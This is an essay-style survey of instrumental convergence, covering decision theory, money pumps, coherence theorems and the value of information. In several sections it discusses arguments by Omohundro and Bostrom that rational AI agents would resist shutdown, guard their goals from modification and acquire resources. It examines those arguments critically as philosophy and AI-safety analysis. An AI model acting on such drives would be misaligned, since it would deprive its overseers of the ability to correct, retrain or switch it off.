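# Which behaviours follow from rationality whatever an agent's goals

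## The claim and the terms needed to state it

Instrumental rationality means taking suitable means to one's ends. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued that certain preferences and behaviours follow from it whatever those ends are. On these accounts, a rational agent prefers more of a good to less, values each further unit less than the one before, keeps its options open, gathers information, protects itself and preserves its existing goals. If the claims hold, an economist can theorise about demand without asking buyers what they like, and an engineer can predict some of a machine's behaviour before learning its goals.

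Suppose an agent has 1,000 hours of computer time, plans well and understands its equipment, but nobody else knows its goal. It might be modelling proteins, searching for prime numbers or rendering a film. An observer can't say what will be on the disks when the time runs out, but she would probably expect the agent to accept another 500 hours if they were free, repair a fault that wastes a tenth of its time, and stop a stranger from deleting its queue of jobs. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), gives an example of the reverse inference. A traveller who finds giant metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet concludes that somebody built them for a purpose, because moving energy efficiently would help with making cars, building computers and many other projects.

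Whether the observer should make her bets turns on several terms that ordinary speech leaves loose.

### Goals, means and options

A goal is an outcome that an agent steers towards. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* gives an informal test, which is that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By this test, a machine that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has making ice cream as a goal.

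A final good is something an agent values for its own sake, and a means is something it values only for what it helps bring about. An agent that models proteins values the finished models as a final good and computing time as a means. A collector who wants to own as much computing time as possible and never use it values that time as a final good. The means described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) include causes (flicking a switch to light a room), parts (playing one measure of a sonata), preconditions (registering for a conference) and the prevention of obstacles (vaccination against an illness that would interrupt the school year). Something can also be a means if it only makes the end more likely.

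A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so as to represent an agent's preferences among them. The protein modeller might simply use the number of finished models, so that an outcome with 40 models gets the number 40. Expected utility is the average of these numbers over an act's possible outcomes, weighted by probability:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

Suppose that a tested method would use up the budget and yield 40 models for certain, while a new method has an even chance of yielding 100 models or none. For the modeller, whose utility is the number of models, the expected utilities are 40 and ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50, so the modeller tries the new method. A contractor whose client needs 40 models and has no use for more assigns utility 1 to any outcome with at least 40 models and 0 to any other. The expected utilities are then 1 for the tested method and ½ for the new one,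 so the contractor chooses the tested method, even though the contractor and the modeller agree about every fact.

An agent's option set is everything it could bring about from its current situation. If two projects need 400 hours each, an agent with 1,000 hours can finish both, either one, or neither. If a fault takes up 300 of those hours, finishing both is no longer in the set.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes coherence among an agent's attitudes from what the agent has reason to do. A madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war, and who knows that a certain button will start it, acts coherently when he presses the button. But if reasons depend on what is really worth having, he ought not to press it. In claims about what rational agents do "whatever their goals", "rational" mostly means coherent, so the madman counts as rational.

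The observer's bet on the 500 free hours is ambiguous. It could express a regularity in what agents finally value, namely that they all prize machine-hours for their own sake, which is plainly false of the modeller. Or it could express a regularity in the means that agents use: hours help with most projects, so most agents will take them. The difference shows once the hours stop helping, when the collector keeps accumulating them and the modeller stops. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone on an aeroplane has bought a ticket because they wanted to get somewhere, not because they have a separate urge to buy tickets. People do sometimes value for its own sake what another agent would treat as a means. Arbital gives the example of curiosity. Evolution gave humans an appetite for learning, whereas a pure paperclip maximiser would work out how many paperclips each fact was worth. Much of the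 economists' theory concerns preferences over goods that people consume, while the AI researchers' claims concern means, so an argument for one kind of regularity needs further support before it applies to the other.

### How much "whatever its goals" can mean

Read strictly, "whatever an agent's goals" means every goal, however silly, so one counterexample refutes the claim. For example, not every rational agent tries to preserve itself, because an agent whose only goal is an empty job queue would allow itself to be deleted if that emptied the queue. The claims that do hold for every goal are often close to restatements of rationality itself, such as that an agent will not choose an act it ranks below another available one.

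A weaker reading is "almost every goal". This allows rare exceptions, but calling them rare requires some way of counting goals, of which there are infinitely many. Arbital proposes counting computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long that work as utility functions and that a realistic computer could handle. A strategy is convergent if the best policy for at least 90% of these programs seems to fall within it. Arbital describes the 90% threshold as arbitrary and the judgement as intuitive, and no one carries out the count. The choice of measure also matters. About half of all bit strings in that range have the full 1,000 bits, so unless the filter removed the long ones, the count would mostly concern long and intricate goals.

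A still weaker claim is that a behaviour is more likely than not when the goal is random, meaning drawn from a probability distribution that favours no outcome over another. Gallow reaches a conclusion of this strength in *Instrumental Divergence*. He finds that even when an agent's desires are random, instrumental rationality biases it towards certain choices, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve its desires. If six random goals in ten favoured protecting the queue, the claim would be true, but four agents in ten would still let the stranger in. Formal theorems about random goals give results of this kind, which are more informative about a large population of agents than about one agent whose goal somebody chose.

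### From consumer theory to machine drives

The oldest of these claims come from economics. Hermann Heinrich Gossen in 1854 and William Stanley Jevons in 1871 argued that each further unit of a good satisfies its owner less than the last. Consumer theory textbooks commonly add the axiom that a buyer prefers a bundle with more of every good. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. Their conditions do not specify which outcomes have high utility.

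The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this theory to machines. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he argued that systems able to redesign themselves would converge on von Neumann's model of a rational agent and would show four "drives": efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. He gives the derivation in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). All computation and physical work use space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), and with more of these an agent can achieve almost any goal better. A rational agent takes the act with the highest expected utility, so it will use its resources more efficiently, avoid destruction, acquire more resources and look for new ways of raising its utility. Omohundro says the four drives appear if having more resources improves the agent's prospects of meeting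 its goals, a condition that later retellings can easily omit.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, defines drives as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them, and adds that nearly all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. His usual example is a robot built to play chess. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, says the robot will resist being switched off, although nobody programmed it to care about survival, because it can't play more chess when it is off. This requires that the robot's goal extend into the future and that the robot understand it is a machine that can be switched off. A robot that cared only about the current game would have no reason to stay on after the game ended. Omohundro overstates the point when he says in the 2007 talk that an outcome in which the agent dies has the lowest possible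 utility for it. If utility is the number of games won, being scrapped after 500 wins ranks above surviving forever and winning none.

Most people now know the argument through two theses that Nick Bostrom stated in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he thinks a highly intelligent machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating decimals of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some means would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five such means and grants exceptions to each. He disliked calling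 them "drives", because filing a tax return serves nearly everyone's purposes and no one has a drive to do it.

| Convergent means | Why it serves many goals | Where Bostrom sees exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can act for its goal then | Software that can copy itself may have little use for any one copy |
| Keeping its final goals | A future self with the same goals will go on serving them | Others reward a change of goal, or part of the goal costs too much to store |
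| Better reasoning and knowledge | Better decisions bring success closer | Reliable advice is at hand, or learning costs more than it returns |
| Better technology | The same inputs yield more of what the agent values | Developing and learning the technology costs too much |
| More resources | Advanced technology can turn matter and energy to almost any use | Acquisition is expensive, or rivals already hold what there is |

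The last row may apply even to agents with modest goals. Bostrom points out that an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use further resources to recount them repeatedly, becoming slightly more certain of the number each time. The contractor with 40 finished models might take the 500 free hours for the same reason. The argument holds only if the agent gives up nothing it cares about to get the extra resources and no better act is available.

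Bostrom states the thesis at different strengths. He introduces it with goals that "almost any" intelligent agent would be likely to pursue, but his formal statement speaks of "many" agents and "a wide range" of goals, which can be a small minority of all goals. In the formal statement, he also infers that agents are likely to pursue a means because it would raise their chance of reaching their goals. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes these two claims, and an example from Arbital shows that the first can be false when the second is true. A traveller could get to San Francisco by paying one person $20,000 for a plane ticket or another person $400. Buying the expensive ticket would help, compared with doing nothing, but no sensible traveller would buy it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument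 also requires an account of what it is to promote, or help, a goal.

### Unpredictable ends, predictable means

Orthogonality and convergence both address the practical problem of how to anticipate an agent more capable than oneself. Bostrom describes three ways to do this. An observer might know what goal the designers intended and trust their skill in building it in. She might know that the agent is a copy of a human mind and expect it to inherit human motives. Or she might look for means that would serve almost any goal. The orthogonality thesis rules out inferring good or sensible ends from high intelligence, so an observer who knows nothing of the agent's origins can reason only about its means. Bostrom claims that she can predict some of these, but not in detail. She can expect the agent to seek resources, for example, without being able to tell what it will do to get them.

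Convergence in turn lends orthogonality some support. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* argues that a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would study electromagnetism once it saw that the knowledge would yield more paperclips, so a lack of curiosity would not make it a poor scientist.

Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent cannot function if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down. He defends a restricted version, on which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. This claim concerns which agents are possible and assigns no probabilities to them, so it does not by itself justify treating an unknown goal as a random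 draw. Armstrong expects the first advanced AI systems to come from particular teams using particular methods, which would probably aim at a narrow range of possible goals.

Philosophers disagree about how much the convergence thesis can support. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent means, but warns that it may predict little, because we often cannot tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing something about its final goals. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI needs a strong version of the thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes one.

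Another doubt is about the kind of agent all these arguments describe. Omohundro's model separates the utility function from the beliefs. Armstrong observes that orthogonality is trivially true for a machine built that way, since one could replace its utility function with another. He treats neural networks and humans, which are not built that way, as the harder case. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. This objection does little to weaken Bostrom's claim about what can exist, because a single design with a replaceable goal is enough to make that claim true. It is a stronger objection to predictions about agents whose goals and skills developed together through learning.

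The first question is which regularities in behaviour follow from the rational pursuit of a goal, and what one must assume about the goal or the surroundings to derive each of them. A separate question is whether those regularities hold for animals, trained neural networks and other learned agents, whose goals may not be separable from the mechanism that pursues them.

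## How little consistency says about what an agent will do

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem underlies Omohundro's argument and much of economics. It concerns lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, such as an even chance of 100 finished protein models or none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern placed four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences among lotteries:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
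- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that yields X with some probability and otherwise Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when the chance of X is high enough, and worse than Y when it is low enough.

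There is a utility function whose expected values rank the lotteries exactly as an agent does if and only if the agent's preferences meet all four axioms.

To see where the numbers come from, suppose an agent prefers a week in Rome to a week in Oslo, and a week in Oslo to staying at home. Rome gets the number 1 and home gets 0. The axioms guarantee that the agent will be indifferent between Oslo for certain and some gamble between Rome and home. If the chance of Rome in that gamble is 0.7, Oslo gets the number 0.7. Independence then lets us replace Oslo with the gamble in any lottery. An even chance of Oslo or home is therefore as good as a 0.35 chance of Rome, so the agent would rather have a 0.4 chance of Rome. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the best outcome, and the agent picks the lottery with the highest chance.

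The theorem makes preferences much easier to describe. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs and infinitely many lotteries, but ten numbers are enough to determine the agent's choice in every case. The axioms put no limit on what those numbers are, so an agent that ranked home above Rome, or its own destruction above both, could satisfy them equally well. In a world without chance, independence and continuity would not apply, and the theorem would amount to little more than the claim that the agent ranks outcomes in order. It would be surprising if this alone implied that the agent wants to survive.

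### A money pump, and a collector who likes swapping

The usual defence of the axioms is that an agent who breaks them can lose money for nothing. Suppose a collector prefers painting A to painting B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function fits these preferences, since A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. She owns A, has $10.00 in cash, and will pay a cent to swap any painting for one she prefers. A dealer offers her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She accepts each time and ends up with A again and $9.97. After 333 such rounds she has A and one cent. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

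Now suppose another collector makes the same 999 trades because she enjoys changing the picture on her wall. Each swap is worth 2 to her, each cent is worth 1, and she doesn't mind which painting she has. Each swap costs her one cent, so it leaves her better off by 2 − 1 = 1. After 333 rounds she has spent $9.99 on changes she wanted, and she is better off by 999 than if she had refused to trade. Her preferences satisfy all four axioms.

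The dealer's records are the same for both women. He could learn more by offering to swap A for B. The woman who likes change would accept, and the woman with circular preferences would refuse. But a refusal wouldn't prove that his customer was inconsistent, because she might enjoy swapping in only one direction.

The same device works for any behaviour. Each outcome can be described as a complete history, including everything the agent observed and did. For any rule for choosing acts, a utility function can then assign 1 to every history in which all the agent's acts follow the rule and 0 to every other history. Following the rule has an expected utility of 1, the highest possible. So even a robot that only twitches maximises the expected value of some utility function. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, an overview by the research group AI Impacts, likewise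 notes that whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this point in 2018 to criticise a common argument about advanced AI. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his reasoning as follows. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so behaviour that maximises a utility function need not be goal-directed. In this debate, goal-directed behaviour means roughly what Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The twitching robot does not do this in any useful sense. Shah thinks people probably will build goal-directed machines, but his reasons are based on what people want machines for,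 not on the theorem.

### Small worlds and grand worlds

How much consistency rules out therefore depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Gallow makes this precise by distinguishing small-world from grand-world decisions, where a "world" is a possible way for things to turn out. A decision is small-world if the same world could result from either of two acts, so that the description of that world leaves out which act the agent chose. In a grand-world decision, each world can result from only one act, and the agent may care about the differences between worlds.

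His main example offers an agent one act that is certain to bring about each world, plus an uncertain act that might bring about any of them. Suppose an agent has three programs, which will fill a disk with protein models, prime numbers or a film, and a fourth that picks one of these at random. If the worlds record only what ends up on the disk, this is a small-world decision. Suppose the agent gives the models utility 10, the primes 4 and the film 1. The random program then has an expected utility of 5, which is higher than the primes or the film but lower than the models. Whatever the utilities are, the random program can't do better than the best of the other three, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. It ties with the best only when the agent likes all three results equally. So an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal can still predict that it won't strictly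 prefer the random program to all the others.

This prediction fails if the description of each world also includes how the disk came to be full. An agent that likes surprises might give utility 12 to any result the random program produces, while keeping 10, 4 and 1 for results it chose itself. It then does best by running the random program.

Gallow proves two general results about one-off decisions. One, Proposition 1, is that if two acts, A and B, differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires make A more rational than B, and infinitely many make B more rational than A. This holds in small worlds and grand ones. If the acts differ, A makes some world more probable than B does, and B makes some other world more probable than A does. An agent that cares only about reaching the first world will choose A, and one that cares only about reaching the second will choose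 B.

Proposition 2 is stronger but holds only for grand-world decisions. For any available act, infinitely many desires make it better than every alternative at once. One such desire assigns utility 1 to every world the act could lead to and 0 to the rest. No other act can lead to any of those worlds, so every other act has an expected utility of 0.

People often have desires like these about their own acts. They keep promises even when doing so leaves them worse off, and most chess players would rather lose than win by moving a piece while their opponent is out of the room. A designer might want the same of a machine, such as a trading program that makes the most profitable legal trade it can find and makes no trade if it finds no legal one.

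Gallow thinks predictions about real machines should allow for such desires. A machine that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculation to seize more resources, and an observer shouldn't rule that out. He notes that many formal studies of instrumental convergence start from small-world decisions, and so already assume something about the agent's goals, namely that it is indifferent to how it gets its results. Neither proposition refutes the convergence thesis, which concerns what agents are likely to do. Gallow addresses that question in Propositions 3 to 5 by drawing the agent's desires at random.

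### Does the threat of exploitation force agents into line?

Writers on AI safety have tried to draw stronger conclusions from consistency by appealing to money pumps. In their terms, one strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. They cite "coherence theorems" as showing that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless its preferences fit some expected-utility function. They conclude that sufficiently advanced machines will behave as maximisers of expected utility, because such machines won't choose dominated strategies. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, goes through the results others have cited and replies that no such theorem exists.

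| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey | Preferences that meet certain axioms fit some expected-utility function | They do not mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They constrain beliefs and leave preferences free |
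| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain axioms behave like probabilities | It concerns neither preferences nor losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities | It applies only to preferences that are already complete and transitive |

Omohundro claimed in 2007 to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's result from an absence of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. Thornley finds that the derivation overlooks both completeness and continuity. The dispute is partly about what "coherence theorem" means. If it means any result of the form "an agent that avoids this kind of mistake has that kind of consistency", the Dutch book arguments and the complete class theorem qualify. But neither shows that an agent with arbitrary preferences must either maximise expected utility or suffer avoidable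 losses.

Most of the argument depends on completeness. Thornley argues that an agent can violate this axiom even though it has to choose something, because there are two ways to have no preference between options. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But an agent may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules such gaps out.

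Philosophers have proposed a money pump against gaps too. Suppose the agent owns the egg and a dollar. Someone offers the album for both, and the agent may accept, since it does not prefer what it has. The same person then offers the egg alone for the album, and again the agent may accept. It now has the egg but has lost the dollar. Unlike the collector with circular preferences, this agent could have declined either trade without acting against its preferences.

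Thornley therefore proposes the rule that an agent should never choose an option it prefers less than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule and has given up the egg and the dollar will then keep the album rather than take the egg alone. The rule protects the agent from every money pump that exploits gaps in its preferences, and Thornley proves that following it never requires the agent to act against those preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices.

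To prove this, suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule could lead to a worse choice only if it forbade B for being worse than A, and so forced the agent to take C when C was worse than B. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw being left with two options worse than A would have kept A.

An agent that has gaps in its preferences and follows this rule does not maximise expected utility over eggs, albums and dollars, because its choice between an album and an egg can depend on what it used to own. But it does maximise some utility function over complete histories, which can be constructed in the same way as the twitching robot's. Thornley's claim that such an agent can't be an expected-utility maximiser is compatible with Shah's premise that every agent is one, because they describe the outcomes differently.

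The remaining axioms are not much better supported. The most careful money pumps are in a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, and Thornley points out that those for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. The money pump for continuity also doesn't guarantee a loss. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C, but be willing to give up A for B to avoid any chance of C, however small. It will pay a cent to remove a 10 per cent risk of C, and the same cent to remove a risk of one in a billion. The agent gets a lower risk of C each time, even if the second payment looks extravagant.

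Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that even the original money pump fails if the standard of rationality is the agent's own preferences among outcomes. At every step, the collector got a painting she preferred. Her loss looks irrational only given a more basic desire, such as a desire for money. But if basic desires are the standard, she can protect them without giving up her circular preferences, by refusing a swap at the crucial moment or changing her preferences temporarily. Thoma concludes that instrumental rationality requires orderly preferences only of agents who want their dispositions to choose to remain stable over time and across situations.

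### Competition and training

Other pressures might make agents consistent even if rationality doesn't require it. Grace accepts that an observer can fit a utility function to any behaviour, but denies that this makes every agent coherent. The collector who wants paintings and money, and keeps losing money, is failing by her own standards, even if a stranger could describe her as someone who loves swapping. Grace thinks such failures could push agents towards coherence in several ways. An agent that notices its losses might reform itself, people might design or select agents that avoid such losses, and coherent agents might outcompete the rest. She concludes that these pressures make goal-directed behaviour more likely but don't guarantee it.

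Self-reform is the least certain of these. The collector can break her circle of preferences by dropping any one of the three, and each choice leaves her with a different favourite painting. Suppose she drops her preference for C over A. She will then pay to swap C for A, which makes her worse off by her present preferences. So although she has a reason to stop her losses, she has no obvious reason to drop any particular preference.

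Competition puts pressure on agents to be consistent, but they can survive it with a good deal of inconsistency. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when every member is consistent. Suppose three directors rank plans X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies with such boards survive in competitive markets. To exploit the circle, someone would have to know about it, want to profit from it and be in a position to offer the trades. Someone who wants a company's money usually has easier methods, such as fraud or better information, which work just as well against consistent victims. Full consistency also takes effort, since comparing every act across finely described outcomes soon requires more computation than is realistic. Competition seems more likely to remove the inconsistencies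 that rivals actually exploit than to remove them all.

The argument from training is stronger. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system so that it repeats whatever earns a high score. If designers score an artificial collector on the paintings and cash it holds at the end of the day, training will tend to remove both circular trading and a love of swapping for its own sake. A defender of coherence arguments can therefore grant that every behaviour maximises some utility function and still expect training to eliminate most of the strange ones. But which utility functions remain depends on the scoring rule. Scoring only results will tend to produce a system that behaves as if it cared only about results, while also deducting points for illegal trades will tend to produce one that behaves as if it cared about legality. In either case, training has less influence on behaviour in situations unlike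 those it covered.

Some defenders state the extra premise openly. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), the online writer johnswentworth considers a setting where each state and act fully determine the next state, and assumes the agent cares only about the state at some final time. This excludes the collector who values the act of swapping, but if the final state includes the dealer's ledger, she could instead value a ledger with 999 entries. If every course of action leaves a different trace in the final state, any course of action is the best way to reach some final state. To rule out any behaviour, one must also assume that the agent cares about the painting and the cash but not the ledger.

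Any regularity stronger than the axioms therefore depends on a premise about which outcomes the agent can care about. Economists who test whether shoppers' choices are consistent first assume that the outcomes are bundles of goods, and that a shopper doesn't also care about, for example, never buying the same thing twice. To claim that a shopper prefers more of every good, they must also assume that none of the goods is unwelcome. To predict that Omohundro's chess robot will resist being switched off, we have to assume that its goal extends into the future and that it doesn't care more about obeying the person at the switch.

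## Does every rational agent prefer more?

The textbook axiom that a buyer prefers more of every good is the strong form of non-satiation. The weak form requires only that the agent always welcomes some further improvement, perhaps in another good. The axioms of expected utility imply neither form, so a consistent agent can violate both.

The table below gives utilities for three people who value something for its own sake. The monarchist wants her country to have exactly one monarch, because having none would make it a republic and having two would probably cause a civil war.

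| Number of units | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, for someone who stops caring after two cups | 0 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Coffee, for someone whom caffeine makes ill | 0 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Monarchs, for the monarchist | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each person can rank any gamble by its expected utility, and so satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but none of these people always prefers more.

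An economist can sometimes save the strong form by redefining the good. Nobody wants more rubbish, so the good becomes rubbish removal, which a householder might always want more of. This doesn't work for coffee that is pleasant up to the second cup and sickening by the fourth, because the drinker sometimes wants more coffee and sometimes wants less. If the good becomes "closeness to two cups", she prefers more of it whenever more is possible, but it reaches its maximum at exactly two cups.

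The weak form allows for both coffee drinkers, provided they would like more of something else. Economists use it to derive that a shopper spends her whole budget. If she had money left over, she could afford a slightly different bundle that she liked better, so she would buy it. But the weak form fails for anyone whose preferences can be fully satisfied. If the monarchist cares only about having one monarch, she has nothing left to want once there is one.

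### More means never hurt an agent that can ignore them

Someone who owns a means doesn't have to use it. The drinker whom a fourth cup makes ill is no worse off with a kilo of coffee beans in her cupboard, because she can leave most of them there. The general argument takes two lines. Let every option in a set S also be in a set S′, and let *a* be the option in S with the highest expected utility. Since *a* is in S′ too, the best option in S′ is at least as good as *a*:

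S ⊆ S′ ⟹ max EU over S′ ≥ max EU over S

The proof works for any utility function, so it applies to both the monarchist and the protein modeller. But it assumes that the agent will find and choose the best option, and that the extra options change neither the results of *a* nor how much *a* is worth to the agent.

To apply the proof to money or computing time, we must show that having more of it enlarges the option set. It is enough to assume free disposal, which means that an agent can leave a resource unused without any loss. An agent with 1,500 hours of computer time can do everything it could have done with 1,000 by leaving 500 unused. Money in a bank comes close to meeting this assumption. An elephant doesn't, because a man who wins one in a raffle has to feed it or pay somebody to take it away, so he can't carry on exactly as before.

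The proof yields only a weak preference, since "at least as good" includes "equally good". Suppose that the protein models and the prime numbers need 400 hours each, the film needs 600, and a half-finished project is worthless. An agent with 1,000 hours can finish any two projects, and one with 1,400 can finish all three. If the agent wants only the models and the primes, the extra 400 hours add nothing. If it wants all three, the extra hours help only if it gets all 400, because 1,399 hours still cover only two projects. The agent strictly prefers the larger set of options when it contains one that the agent likes better than everything in the smaller set.

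Whenever the larger set adds a genuinely new option, some goal makes the preference strict. Tarsney, whose measures of power start from nested sets like these, proves this for sets of lotteries. If the larger set includes a lottery that the agent couldn't have produced from the smaller set, even by choosing at random among its options, some utility functions rank the new lottery above all the old ones.

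The difference between weak and strict preference matters when getting the extra resource involves some risk or sacrifice. As Tarsney notes, an agent that strictly prefers the larger set may run some risk to get it, while an indifferent agent will run none. So an observer who knows that the agent cares only about results, and that unused hours lapse, can predict that it won't give anything up to avoid receiving 500 more hours, but she can't predict that it will give anything up to get them.

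Like the agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips, an agent that cares only about its home planet can strictly prefer more means. Bostrom suggests that it could use matter from elsewhere to build defences around the planet and computers that work out better ways of arranging it. The monarchist wants only one king, but she might likewise want a larger army.

### Information adds plans

Free information also enlarges an agent's option set. Consider a wine grower who must either pick her grapes today or wait a week. Picking today is worth 60 to her whatever the weather. Waiting is worth 100 if the week is dry and 10 if there is a storm, and she puts the chance of a storm at 0.4. Waiting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64, so she waits.

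Now let her consult a perfect forecast first, for nothing. The table multiplies each utility by the probability of the weather in that column.

| | Dry | Storm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick today | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Wait | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| Better act in each column | 60 | 24 | 84 |

Without the forecast, the grower must choose one row for both kinds of weather, and the better row totals 64. With the forecast, she can wait if the week will be dry and pick if it won't, which totals 84. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) uses the same arithmetic to show that perfect information never lowers expected utility, because the best entries from each column can't add up to less than the best single row.

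The statistician I. J. Good published a more general theorem in 1967, which also covers imperfect evidence. It concerns an agent that maximises expected utility and updates by conditionalisation, meaning that when it learns *e* it replaces the probability of each state with the probability of that state given *e*. If the evidence is free, then

Σ P(*e*) × max EU(act | *e*) ≥ max EU(act)

The left side is the agent's expected utility if it looks at the evidence before choosing, and the right side is its expected utility if it chooses now. The left side is larger whenever the evidence might change the agent's choice for the better. With a forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time in either kind of weather, the grower picks after a storm warning and waits otherwise, which gives her an expected utility of 75.2. A forecast that is right 52 per cent of the time would change her estimate of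 the risk slightly, but she would wait whatever it predicted, so it would not raise her expected utility.

Information adds to an agent's option set without removing anything, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Without the forecast, the grower can only pick or wait. The forecast adds two plans, picking only after a storm warning and picking only after a prediction of dry weather, and she keeps the original two. Tarsney uses this reasoning to treat gathering information as one way of gaining power.

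Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of Good's argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits the result to Leonard Savage as well as Good, and extends it to evidence that changes an agent's probabilities without making the agent certain of anything, such as a glimpse of a cloud at dusk.

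Good's theorem compares having some evidence with having none, and in 1951 and 1953 the statistician David Blackwell extended the comparison to different sources of evidence. If the grower's neighbour hears the forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time over a bad telephone line, which reverses one message in four at random, the neighbour's version is right with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. The grower could imitate it by reversing a quarter of her own messages at random, so she can follow any plan the neighbour can. Statisticians call the neighbour's version a garbling of the original.

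*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents Blackwell's theorem as the equivalence of three conditions on a pair of sources:

- One source is a garbling of the other.
- Every strategy an agent could carry out with the garbled source, it could also carry out with the original.
- Every agent that maximises expected utility likes the original at least as much, whatever its prior probabilities and whatever it stands to lose.

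A garbling is clearly never better than the original. The converse is more surprising. If everyone agrees that one source is at least as good as another, the second must be a garbling of the first. The proof represents a plan by the probability of each act in each state of the world. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) gives the example of someone deciding about a patient who is in one of two states. Without evidence, the decision-maker must choose a given act with the same probability in both states. If the patient has a cough with probability 0.9 in one state and 0.5 in the other, the decision-maker can give the act those probabilities by choosing it only when the patient has a cough.

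Any random mixture of two plans that a source allows is also allowed, so the plans form a convex set. If a second source isn't a garbling of the first, it allows some plan outside the first source's set. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses the separating hyperplane theorem to show that a flat surface divides this plan from the set. The surface's coefficients give a payoff for each act in each state, and an agent with those payoffs does strictly better with the second source.

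*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) points out that Blackwell's ranking leaves many pairs of sources unranked, because it requires all agents to agree. If one forecaster is good at predicting storms and another at predicting frost, growers with different crops will disagree about which to consult. Every agent that meets Good's conditions would accept either forecast if it were free, but predicting which one an agent would choose requires knowing something about its goals and situation.

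### When extra options leave an agent worse off

Finding the best option takes effort, which the proof doesn't account for. Ten yes-or-no decisions make 1,024 possible plans, and twenty make more than a million. Gallow observes that an agent can rationally prefer a shorter, curated menu of options, and that having a longer menu than its neighbours may cause resentment and competition. Knowledge and intelligence also take resources to maintain. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself to it for life and digests part of its own brain.

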